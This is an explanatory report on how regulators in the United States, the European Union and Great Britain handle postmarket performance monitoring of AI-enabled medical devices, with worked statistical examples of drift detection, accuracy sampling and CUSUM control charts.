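In Section XI, the FDA recommends responding "in a timely manner" but does not suggest how often to measure accuracy, how many patients to include, or how large a drop in accuracy should lead to action.

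### A plan for a sepsis alert

Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device shows how much a manufacturer has to decide for itself. It reads 115 items from a patient's electronic record and shows clinicians "Sepsis Risk High" if it predicts sepsis within 24 hours. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* reports the results of the device's premarket study, which covered 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. The device flagged 79.4% of encounters with sepsis and left 89.5% of the others unflagged. About 3% of patients had sepsis, and 11.7% of the individual flags were correct.

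The plan below is invented, but it follows the parts that the FDA recommends.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer could do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Every three months, ask physicians to review a random sample of flagged and unflagged encounters from each hospital |
| Patients and prevalence | Track patients' ages, the wards they are on, and the share who develop sepsis |
| Input data | Compare recent vital signs and laboratory results with those in the premarket study |
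| Data integrity | Count missing, duplicate and unreadable values every day |
| User behavior | Record how often clinicians open a flag and how soon they do so |
| Corrective action | Repair faulty data feeds, turn off flags at an affected hospital, or retrain the model |
| Communication | Send each hospital its current results every three months, and report urgent problems the same day |

The checks differ in how fast they work and what they can detect. If a laboratory renames a blood test and the device stops receiving the results, the daily count of missing values would show the fault the next morning, while the physicians' review might not reveal it for three months. But the review could detect a problem that leaves the inputs looking normal, such as a new definition of sepsis.

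Tracking prevalence helps explain changes in how often a device's flags are correct. If the share of patients with sepsis fell from 3% to 2% and the device's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 8% of its flags would be correct, down from 11.7%. Clinicians might begin to ignore them, and the manufacturer would see this in records of how often clinicians open a flag.

Deciding when a result is bad enough to act on is harder. According to Innolitics, the premarket study's target was a 95% confidence interval entirely above 80%, both for encounters with sepsis and for those without. The device met the target for encounters without sepsis but not for those with sepsis, where the result was 79.4%, with an interval of 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA cleared it anyway. An alarm set at 80% would therefore go off on the first day if the device performed exactly as it had in the study. If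 the baseline were 79.4% instead, a later result of 76% might not reflect any change in performance.

### When a plan is compulsory

Whether a manufacturer needs such a plan depends on how its device reached the market. For a 510(k), the FDA generally does not require one unless a special control for that type of device does. For a De Novo request, the FDA may decide that monitoring is necessary to control the new device type's risks and write a special control that requires a plan. For a PMA, the FDA can make a plan a condition of approval.

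About 96% of the entries on the FDA's list of AI devices came through 510(k), so a plan is voluntary for most manufacturers unless their device type has such a control. They still have a reason to offer one, because the FDA states in the draft that a plan may reduce uncertainty and help it evaluate how the sponsor controls risks. For example, a sponsor with little data on older patients could promise to measure accuracy in that group after sale.

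The consequences are less clear if a manufacturer volunteers a plan and then neglects it. The FDA generally does not check compliance with the quality-system rules when it reviews a 510(k), although it may look at details that matter to the decision. After sale, an inspector could ask whether the company follows its own procedures, but this gives the FDA less power than a special control would.

### Special controls that require monitoring

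Sepsis software is the clearest example of compulsory monitoring. In April 2024, Prenosis obtained De Novo authorization for Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses up to 22 inputs to place patients in one of four risk categories. It is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. The FDA's order (2024) created a new device type with seven special controls. The last requires the manufacturer to develop and implement a "post-market performance management plan" that regularly assesses the device in real use.

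The plan must include methods for detecting changes in performance, identifying why performance differs from the premarket study, and assessing the effect on safety and effectiveness. It must also include procedures for telling users how well the device currently performs. These requirements are binding, unlike the similar ones that the FDA recommended to all manufacturers nine months later.

These requirements also apply to later products of the same type. In April, the FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's device under the regulation it had created for ImmunoScore, the predicate device. Bayesian Health therefore has to monitor its device, even though the device went through the 510(k) route. The monitoring requirement does not apply to sepsis software that hospitals use without FDA authorization.

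The sepsis control requires "regular" assessment but does not specify an interval or a minimum accuracy. The manufacturer must inform users of the results but does not have to send them to the FDA. A company could comply by reviewing a few hundred records once a year, if it could defend this as adequate.

Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official responsible for digital health, used ImmunoScore as an example at a public meeting later that year. In *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, Paulsen (2024) says that generative AI may introduce new risks that call for a De Novo request, and that the resulting special controls could include a monitoring plan.

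The FDA set a stricter control for software that helps dermatologists assess suspicious skin lesions. The Federal Register notice *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) moved these devices from class III to class II, effective April 24. A manufacturer must show that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it. The device itself must detect at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the manufacturer justifies a lower figure on clinical grounds. Data collected after sale must then show that the device meets these standards, unless the FDA decides the premarket data are sufficient.

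This control gives the FDA more power than the sepsis control does. The agency must find the surveillance protocol appropriate, the manufacturer must send it periodic updates, and the results can be judged against a numerical standard. But the protocol must include requirements for starting the surveillance and enrolling patients, which suggests a study that ends when it has enough data. Such a study could miss a decline in performance that begins five years after sale.

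The requirement grew out of a July 2022 meeting of the FDA's outside advisers. Most of them thought the FDA did not have enough information to write special controls for these devices, and the panel suggested adding algorithm drift in real use to the list of risks. The FDA replied that the two devices it had already approved, MelaFind and Nevisense, have algorithms that do not change with use. A fixed model can still become less accurate when patients or equipment change, so this reply addresses only the concern about models that continue to learn. The FDA did accept that doctors using a device might become less accurate over time, or might never match the results of retrospective studies, so it added the surveillance requirement.

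The same decision removed another postmarket duty, the annual reports that PMA holders must file with the FDA. The agency concluded that skin lesion devices no longer needed them. Surveillance under a special control partly replaces the reports, but the FDA can waive that surveillance.

Postmarket testing can also fill a gap in the original evidence. DermaSensor is a device that helps doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient. When the FDA authorized it, the agency required the manufacturer to test it further in demographic groups representative of the US population, according to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*. This testing would show whether the device works in patients whom the premarket study had not covered well, but not necessarily whether its accuracy was changing.

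Other special controls for AI do not require a monitoring plan. In June 2026 the FDA added rules for software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images and comes with a PCCP. *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), lists requirements for testing, documenting planned changes and labeling. The label must summarize the device's current performance, but no control requires the manufacturer to keep measuring that performance in hospitals. Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the devices on the FDA's list, so the controls chosen for imaging software matter more than those for sepsis or skin lesions.

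### What every manufacturer must do

All devices, whether or not they use AI, are subject to basic requirements called general controls, which include quality-system rules and adverse event reporting (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*).

On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced most of its own quality-system requirements with the international standard ISO 13485, though it considers the two substantially similar overall. A manufacturer must control design changes, deal with products that do not meet their specifications, and correct and prevent faults. The standard also requires it to gather information after production about whether its devices meet requirements. This gives the FDA some basis for expecting every manufacturer to look for problems. But the standard covers products from syringes to scanners, and it does not require a software company to measure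 sensitivity. The 2025 draft guidance still cites the old sections of the regulation, which the FDA will have to update in a final version.

Under Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, manufacturers must also report within 30 calendar days that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. If an event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, the deadline is five working days.

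These reports work best when a single event shows that something went wrong, such as a pump delivering ten times the intended dose. A loss of accuracy is harder to detect. Suppose a hospital has 20 patients a week with bleeding on a head CT scan, and the sensitivity of its detection program falls from 90% to 80%. The program now misses four bleeds a week instead of two. Each missed bleed looks like the errors the manufacturer disclosed before sale, so the radiologist has no particular reason to report it.

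The FDA counts a failure to meet the performance claims on the label as a malfunction, so the fall in sensitivity to 80% could itself be reportable. However, the fall will go unnoticed unless someone calculates the sensitivity. The reporting rules require a manufacturer to act on information that it has or could reasonably obtain, but they do not require it to run the kind of study that would produce this figure.

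Part 806, on corrections and removals, requires a manufacturer to report to the FDA within 10 working days if it repairs, modifies or withdraws a marketed device to reduce a risk to health. Lowering an alert threshold because the program misses too many bleeds would probably require a report, but an update that only makes the program faster normally would not. When an action needs no report, the manufacturer must keep a record of why.

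### Orders for postmarket studies

The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device after sale, under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The power covers class II and class III devices that meet at least one of these conditions:

- Failure of the device would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.
- The FDA expects significant use of the device in children.
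- The device stays in the body for more than a year.
- The device sustains or supports life and patients use it outside a medical facility.

Software that sends stroke patients for urgent treatment could meet the condition on serious consequences, and software that measures bone age could meet the one on use in children. Software that sharpens MRI images might meet neither.

A section 522 order is binding, even if the manufacturer never offered to monitor the device. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a surveillance plan and must begin surveillance within 15 months of the order. The FDA can generally require up to 36 months of surveillance, or longer for devices used in children.

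This power suits a specific concern, such as evidence that a stroke program misses more blockages on one brand of scanner. It is poorly suited to routine monitoring because the FDA has to identify a question for each device before it issues an order, and a slow decline in performance may give it no reason to ask one. By the time surveillance begins, the manufacturer may also have replaced the version that caused the concern.

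### The status of the draft guidance

When the FDA published its draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025, it specifically asked for comments on the approach to performance monitoring, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices*. The two main trade associations for device companies, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, asked the agency to revise the draft and tailor its recommendations to different types of device. They argued that the draft concentrated on complex devices and did not address simpler ones, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

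Software that clinicians can easily check may not need as much formal surveillance as software they can't, even if the models are equally complex. When a program outlines the heart on an ultrasound image, the user can see and correct a bad outline. A wrong sepsis score gives no such visible sign of error.

The FDA was then slow to finalize the guidance. For fiscal year 2026, it put the final version on its B-list, for documents it will publish if resources permit. For fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, it moved the document to its A-list of top priorities, as Taylor reported the next day. The FDA accepted comments on its priorities until November 30. There was no sign of a final version by early December. Even when final, the guidance will not make monitoring compulsory.

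### The 2025 request for comment

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, the agency said that manufacturers mainly test these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests do not reliably predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. Comments were due by December 1.

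The questions covered six areas. Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, describe them in more detail:

- which measures of safety, effectiveness and reliability people use, and over what period
- which tools they use to monitor devices, and when human experts review the results
- where the data come from, and how people deal with incomplete records or incompatible systems
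- what triggers a closer investigation, and how people respond to a decline
- how the behavior of users affects performance, and how design or training can help
- what obstacles and incentives exist, and how to protect patients' privacy

In its request, the FDA asked for much of what its draft guidance had left out. Section XI of the draft recommends that manufacturers detect and respond to a decline, but does not say what counts as one. The agency asked practitioners what they used as a trigger, which suggests that it did not yet have a standard it was ready to recommend, almost nine months after publishing the draft.

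The request created no new duties. Yoo and Bailey, who advise companies at the law firm Fenwick, think the FDA may later require monitoring plans in applications. They urged manufacturers to describe their practical and commercial constraints before the agency decided. A company might point out, for example, that it cannot carry out a plan to measure accuracy unless hospitals share patients' outcomes.

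### The European Union

Article 83 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires every manufacturer to have a postmarket surveillance system proportionate to its device's risk. The system must actively and systematically collect data on quality, performance and safety throughout the device's life, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The manufacturer must use the results to update its risk assessment, clinical evaluation and instructions, and to take corrective action where necessary.

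Surveillance normally includes postmarket clinical follow-up, in which the manufacturer keeps collecting clinical data to confirm that the device is safe and performs as intended. For example, the manufacturer of the CT program could compare its results with radiologists' final diagnoses at several hospitals each year. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must also write periodic safety reports, at least every year for the two highest risk classes and every two years for the class below them.

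Article 87 of the MDR requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Article 88 also requires them to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. A rise in missed bleeds could therefore be reportable even if no single miss was, but, as in the United States, only if someone notices and counts the misses.

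The MDR requires the manufacturer's surveillance plan to contain suitable indicators and threshold values, but it does not mention accuracy measures for AI, and the manufacturer chooses the indicators and thresholds. Two companies selling similar CT programs could set their sensitivity thresholds at 85% and 75%, and each would have to justify its choice only to the organization that certifies its device.

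The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's life and to check that the system still complies with the Act (Article 72). High-risk systems include medical devices that an outside body must assess, which covers most diagnostic software. A manufacturer can build this monitoring into the surveillance system it already runs under the MDR.

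Article 72 does not bind device manufacturers yet. As adopted, the Act applies the high-risk requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2, 2028.

The Act also places duties on hospitals, which it calls deployers. According to *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025), a hospital will have to follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, watch for unexpected results, report relevant incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The logs could help a manufacturer determine when a fault began, but a slow decline in performance may take longer than six months to notice. The FDA has no comparable rule, because it regulates devices and their manufacturers more than the hospitals that use them.

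### What European radiologists recommend

Cuocolo and colleagues wrote for the European Society of Radiology, which wanted to turn these general duties into practical advice. They reported a survey by the society in which only 29% of respondents who used AI devices, and 10% of those who did not use AI, considered themselves familiar with the MDR and postmarket surveillance.

Two experts drafted 13 recommendations, and a panel of 14 voted on them. A recommendation passed if at least 75% of the panel agreed. Eight passed in the first round. The drafters revised the other five, and four of those passed in the second round.

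The panel wants each manufacturer to provide a platform where hospitals can report problems and see performance data as they accumulate. The platform should be ready when a hospital starts using the device. It should display the device's original accuracy with its margin of error, so that users can compare new results with it. Manufacturers should also review the data and present them to hospitals periodically, for example every 6 to 12 months.

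The panel also wants hospitals to collect data centrally. Some manufacturers rely on doctors to report errors voluntarily, which can give misleading results because a busy radiologist may report a dramatic error and ignore ten ordinary ones. A semi-automated system run by dedicated staff would give a more complete count. Every hospital that uses a device should be able to request the combined results, which would help it tell whether a problem was its own or affected everyone.

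For some devices, the hospital has to create data it would not otherwise have. Software that reconstructs a clear image from a faster or lower-dose scan may leave no conventional image for comparison. The panel recommends periodically producing images without the AI to check whether the software has removed real detail or added false detail.

Hospitals often use AI products from several companies, so the panel calls for common technical standards that would let one platform monitor them all. Without such standards, a department with ten products might have to check ten separate websites.

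The recommendations are more specific about who should see the results, and how often, than Section XI of the FDA's draft. But they are the opinions of a small group of medical imaging specialists and are not binding. The panel did not test whether such a platform would detect declines sooner. It also did not recommend how large a decline should be before a hospital stops using a device.

### Great Britain

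New postmarket surveillance regulations took effect in Great Britain on June 16, 2025. They apply to medical devices, including software, that manufacturers place on the market on or after that date. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

The British regulations resemble the MDR. Each manufacturer must have a surveillance plan and actively collect information about its device in use. It must report serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days, or sooner if a patient has died or there is a serious threat to public health. It must also look for trends in less serious incidents and write regular reports on its findings.

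The regulations have no separate requirements for AI. A manufacturer of a sepsis alert has to decide for itself which changes in patients, inputs or accuracy to watch, as it would in the EU. The AI Airlock project on monitoring across hospitals could help the MHRA develop more specific expectations, but the project is voluntary and covers only a few products.

### Firmer duties, but no common thresholds

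The main difference between the three systems is whether a manufacturer has to look for problems before anyone complains.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written monitoring plan | Only for some devices, through a special control or PMA condition | For every device | For every device |
| Deadline for reporting a serious injury | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | 15 days, or sooner for the gravest cases | 15 days, or sooner for the gravest cases |
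| Reporting of trends in less serious incidents | No general requirement | Required | Required |
| Regular reports on safety | Annual reports for PMA devices | Required, less often for lower-risk devices | Required, less often for lower-risk devices |
| Monitoring rules specific to AI | Draft recommendations, and special controls for a few device types | AI Act, from August 2027 at the earliest | None |
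| General limit on loss of accuracy | None | None | None |

European and British duties are firmer in most of these respects. A company that sells the CT program in Germany must monitor it actively, but could sell it in the United States with a 510(k) clearance and no AI monitoring plan. The FDA can still be more demanding about a particular type of device. Its 90% standard for skin lesion software is more precise than anything in the MDR or the British regulations.

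Legal requirements do not guarantee good monitoring. According to Cuocolo and colleagues, European law clearly establishes surveillance of AI in principle, but it does not happen in practice because the requirements and standards are unclear. A manufacturer can have a complete surveillance file and still lack the patient outcomes it would need to calculate sensitivity.

No single threshold would suit all AI devices. A fall of five percentage points in sensitivity could be dangerous in software that decides which X-rays radiologists will not read, but much less serious in software that only changes the order in which radiologists read them. Regulators could require each manufacturer to publish, before sale, the result that would make it investigate and the result that would make it withdraw the device. The MDR requires threshold values in the surveillance plan, but these plans are not public,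 so a hospital generally cannot look up how far a device's accuracy would have to fall before the manufacturer acted.

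## How monitoring detects a fall in performance

Staff can monitor a device's inputs, such as patients' ages or the brightness of their scans, and its outputs, such as the share of patients it flags. They can also measure its accuracy by comparing the outputs with a reference standard. A computer can check inputs and outputs within minutes, at almost no cost per patient, but measuring accuracy usually requires a confirmed diagnosis, an expert's opinion or a long wait for the outcome.

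### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

A program can become less accurate while its outputs look the same. In the example below, a program examines 1,000 patients before and after a change in the hospital's scanners.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 45 of 900 | 55 of 900 |
| All patients flagged | 135 | 135 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
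| Specificity | 95% | 94% |

A hospital that tracked only the number of flags would see no change. The number can also rise while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were sick, the program would flag 180 of them and 40 of the 800 healthy ones, or 220 in all.

Changes in inputs are just as ambiguous. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether an alarm could occur without any loss of accuracy. They altered the numbers that two public chest X-ray models use internally to represent an image, choosing changes that each model's final step ignores. All the outputs stayed the same to at least 12 decimal places. A statistical test on the internal numbers still raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none.

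Badea and colleagues also distorted the images in 30 ways, for example with blur, noise and rotation. The test on internal numbers raised an alarm for 97% of the distortions, and the test on outputs for 52%. The average change in the predicted probabilities best predicted how much worse those probabilities became, but the test on internal numbers best predicted the fall in AUC, so no single signal was best for both. The distortions were artificial and both models performed poorly on these images even before distortion, so a hospital should not expect the same alarm rates.

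Checks that do not need a reference standard are still worth running because they quickly catch obvious faults, such as a laboratory feed that has gone blank or a model that flags every patient. *State of the AI* (2026) describes how one radiology group monitors the AI it developed. Software emails technical staff when a program fails or uses too much memory. The team also reviews weekly charts of use, failures and drift to find trends that the daily checks miss.

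### Testing whether the inputs have changed

Inputs vary from week to week by chance, so a hospital needs a way to tell this variation from a lasting change. The usual method is a two-sample test, which estimates how often two samples would differ by at least the observed amount if nothing had changed.

For a single input such as age, the hospital can compare two samples of patients with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the age at which the shares of younger patients differ most. If 40% of last year's patients and 55% of this month's were under 60, and no other age gave a wider gap, the test statistic would be 0.15. Whether a gap of that size is surprising depends on the number of patients in each sample.

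Images need more steps:

1. Take a reference sample of images from a period when the program worked well, and a recent sample.
2. Use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers.
3. Calculate a distance between the two samples. A common choice is maximum mean discrepancy, which is close to zero when the samples are alike.
4. Shuffle the images between the samples at random and calculate the distance again, many times.
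5. Count how often the shuffled samples are at least as far apart as the real ones.

Badea and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of 200 images, then shuffled the images between the sets 999 times and measured the distance after each shuffle. If 9 of the shuffled distances had matched or exceeded the original, the p-value would have been (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 0.01.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) reports experiments on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. The model checked each X-ray for 14 findings, and a text-reading program extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports. The researchers compared samples of 500 images from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. The model's average AUC barely changed, but a test that combined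 the images with the model's outputs detected the change in the data after some delay.

Kore and colleagues then created artificial drift by adding more patients of one kind. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but missed increases in patients over 65 until they reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference, but it means a hospital cannot assume its drift test protects all groups of patients equally.

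Sample size mattered even more. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected an increase in male patients only when it reached 40%, and with 500 images it missed even a 40% increase. A large radiology provider might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor a model's inputs as well as its accuracy. The pandemic result only partly supports this. If accuracy really was stable, the alarm detected a change that had not harmed the model's performance. But an average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them, and the program that read the reports may have become less reliable. The alarm was therefore a good reason to measure accuracy more carefully.

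An alarm about inputs can also show that the hospital's accuracy checks are out of date. If a program wrongly flags 10% of healthy men and 20% of healthy women, and a hospital always reviews 90 healthy men and 10 healthy women, it will estimate a false alarm rate of 11%. If its patients change from mostly men to 90% women, the true rate will rise to 19%, but the estimate will stay at 11%.

Testing many inputs at once can produce alerts that are unrelated to drift. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a monitor tracked 22 inputs and raised an alert when any of them passed a fixed limit. Alerts appeared before the researchers introduced any drift, and did not become more common as the drift grew.

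### What it costs to measure accuracy

A hospital or manufacturer can measure the program's accuracy directly by having experts review a sample of cases. The sample must include patients the program did not flag, or it cannot reveal missed disease. The experts should work without seeing the program's answers, which could mislead them. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

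The main cost comes from finding enough patients with the disease. A manufacturer that wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of confirmed positive cases it needs is approximately

n = (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 69.

In the normal distribution, the value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and 0.842 to the 80%. Among 69 patients with the disease, the program would miss about 7 at its original sensitivity and about 14 after the fall.

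If 1% of patients have the disease, experts must review about 6,900 random cases to find 69 positives. At two minutes each, that would take 230 hours. The cost depends heavily on how common the disease is and how small a fall the manufacturer wants to detect:

| Situation | Positives needed | Random cases to review |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from 90% to 80%, 1% prevalence | 69 | 6,900 |
| Fall from 90% to 80%, 4% prevalence | 69 | 1,725 |
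| Fall from 90% to 85%, 1% prevalence | 253 | 25,300 |

The calculation also assumes that the original 90% sensitivity is known exactly. If the manufacturer has to estimate that figure from a sample, it needs about 157 positives from each period.

A hospital that performs 50 head CT scans a week, 4% of which show bleeding, would need about eight months to collect 69 positive scans. If only 1% showed bleeding, it would need more than two and a half years, and the manufacturer might have replaced the program by then.

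Subgroups have the same problem even at large hospitals. To test a group that makes up a tenth of patients, a hospital with 1% prevalence must review either 69,000 random cases or 6,900 cases from that group. Testing five groups separately also gives five chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall chance near 5%, the hospital must test each group at the 1% significance level, which requires about 107 positives per group.

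Experts can review fewer cases if they select them carefully. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes grouping cases by the model's score, sampling more heavily from the groups where reviews will be most informative, and weighting the results to represent all cases. The paper also identifies situations where this method saves little work.

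For example, a program might leave 9,425 patients unflagged, 20 of whom have the disease. If experts review 1,000 of them at random, their estimate of the number missed will have a standard error of about 13, which is too large to be very useful. If 15 of the 20 are among the 425 patients with scores just below the threshold, reviewing all 425, plus 575 of the others at random, would reduce the standard error to about 9 with the same amount of work. The gain would disappear if the program had begun to give its missed cases very low scores, as it might after a fault in the data.

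### A control chart for missed cases

A control chart updates a running total after each case and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit, whereas a test on a fixed batch of cases gives a result only when the batch is complete. Hospitals already use control charts to track clinicians' skills. For example, *Learning Curve of Ultrasound-Guided Percutaneous Needle Biopsy for Pleural Lesions* used one to judge when doctors had learned a procedure.

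The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is good at detecting small, lasting changes. The user chooses an acceptable and an unacceptable failure rate. For a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, these are 10% and 20% of cases missed. A miss is twice as likely at the unacceptable rate, so each miss adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693, to a running total. A detection is slightly less likely (80% instead of 90%), so each detection adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118. The total is never allowed below zero, because a long good period could otherwise push it far down and delay the alarm after a later fall in sensitivity.

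| Confirmed case | Result | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected | −0.118 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3 | Detected | −0.118 | 0.575 |
| 4 | Detected | −0.118 | 0.457 |
| 5 | Missed | +0.693 | 1.150 |
| 6 | Detected | −0.118 | 1.032 |
| 7 | Missed | +0.693 | 1.725 |

At 90% sensitivity, the program detects nine cases for each one it misses. The nine detections subtract 1.06, more than the miss adds, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 80%, it detects four cases for each miss. Those four detections subtract 0.47, less than the miss adds, so the total tends to climb.

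The choice of limit is a compromise between false alarms and delay. These are approximate averages for a chart that starts at zero:

| | Limit of 3 | Limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases until a false alarm, if sensitivity stays at 90% | 580 | 1,750 |
| Cases until an alarm, if sensitivity is 80% | 51 | 73 |
| Time to detect the fall with 20 bleeds a week | 2.6 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| Time to detect the fall with 2 bleeds a week | 26 weeks | 37 weeks |

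With a limit of 3, a large hospital would get a false alarm about every seven months but would detect a real fall in less than three weeks. A small hospital would take half a year to detect the same fall. Neither hospital can use the chart unless it can identify the cases the program missed. If random review is the only way to do this and prevalence is 1%, a hospital must do about 100 reviews for each confirmed case, or about 5,100 for 51 cases.

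Charts can also monitor inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024) simulated 60 days with 100 images a day and detected a change from adults' to children's chest X-rays. Detecting such a change is useful for finding scans sent to the wrong program, but it is much easier than detecting a gradual loss of accuracy.

### Late and missing outcomes

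A chart of accuracy can include only cases whose outcomes are known. Radiologists may confirm a brain bleed within hours, but a cancer that a screening program missed may not appear for two years. An alarm triggered by such missed cancers would reflect how the program performed two years earlier.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested how delayed outcomes affect monitoring by simulating about 300 cases a day and raising an alarm when precision (positive predictive value) fell by more than 5%. When outcomes were available instantly, the alarm came soon after the decline began. With delays of months to years, which the paper describes as realistic in mental health, no alarm came within the simulated period. A hospital facing such delays has to rely on early signs, such as changes in inputs, to decide when to order an expert review.

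A hospital never learns some of its patients' outcomes. A patient whose bleed the program and the radiologist both missed may go home and later seek help at another hospital. If the program detects 80 of 100 bleeds, but the hospital learns of only half of the 20 the program missed, the hospital's records will show 80 detected out of 90. The apparent sensitivity would be 89% instead of 80%, close enough to the claimed 90% that nobody would investigate.

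The problem is worse if doctors check only flagged patients, because the program's sensitivity then appears to be 100%. Statisticians call this verification bias. Checking a random sample of unflagged patients can correct it, but the sample has to be large. In the earlier example, where 20 of 9,425 unflagged patients had the disease, a random sample of 1,000 would include about two patients with the disease, and about 12% of the time it would include none.

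### Using language models to find the right answers

Language models can reduce the work of finding out which patients had the disease. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes a study by Rohren and colleagues in which GPT-4o read the radiologists' reports on 332,809 head CT scans from 37 practices. The researchers compared its reading of each report with the output of a commercial program that detects bleeding. The 2025 paper tested whether several language models together could read such reports better than one. It recommends monitoring the language models too, to find the kinds of report that most of them misread.

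Small error rates in the labels can have a large effect. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) examines how this effect depends on prevalence. A calculation shows why prevalence matters. In this example, the detection program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The language model correctly labels 95% of scans with bleeding and 99% of those without, and its errors are unrelated to the program's.

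| In 10,000 scans | 1% show bleeding | 20% show bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds correctly labeled | 95 | 1,900 |
| Healthy scans wrongly labeled as bleeds | 99 | 80 |
| Labeled bleeds that the program flagged | about 90 | 1,714 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 47% | 87% |

At 1% prevalence, more than half of the scans labeled as bleeds show no bleed, so the program looks far worse than it is. An expert can correct this by re-reading the scans where the program's result differs from the label. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a monitoring system for medical imaging that gets labels from anonymized reports and lets local staff inspect each mismatch. As in silent deployment, an expert should also re-read a random sample of the scans where the program's result matches the report.

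### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

When treatment makes correct warnings look like false alarms, the people monitoring the AI have to estimate what would have happened without treatment. Two papers by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and the FDA propose ways to do this.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses inverse propensity weighting. This method relies on flagged patients who happened not to receive the treatment, and gives each one more weight the rarer such patients are. In an invented example, a program flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors most often treat those at highest risk.

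| | Very high risk | High risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Would deteriorate if untreated | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Chance of going untreated | 10% | 50% | |
| Untreated patients | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Untreated patients who deteriorate | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Weight per patient | 10 | 2 | |
| Weighted number who deteriorate | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Among the untreated patients, 8 of 26 deteriorate, or 31%. This understates the program's accuracy because doctors left mainly lower-risk patients untreated. The weights correct for this by counting each untreated patient at very high risk as ten patients, since only one in ten such patients went untreated. After weighting, 40 of 100 patients deteriorate, so the program's true positive predictive value is 40%.

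The researchers put these weighted results into a CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total. If the required positive predictive value is 40%, each flagged patient adds 0.4, and each one who deteriorates untreated also subtracts the weight assigned to that patient. Over the 100 patients in the table, the chart adds 40 and subtracts 40, so it stays level. If fewer untreated patients deteriorate than the standard implies, the chart climbs toward an alarm.

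The method needs some untreated patients in every risk group. Doctors may follow a more accurate program more closely, which would leave fewer such patients. Large weights also make the chart erratic, since a single patient with a weight of 10 can undo the increases from 25 others. The hospital also has to know why doctors treated some patients and not others. If doctors left patients untreated because they looked well, and nobody recorded this, the weights will be wrong.

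Hospitals could avoid the last problem by deciding at random which patients to treat, with known probabilities. Random treatment is hard to justify for a dangerous condition with an effective treatment. It may be acceptable in the researchers' example, where a program predicts hospital readmission and the treatment is a follow-up appointment within five days.

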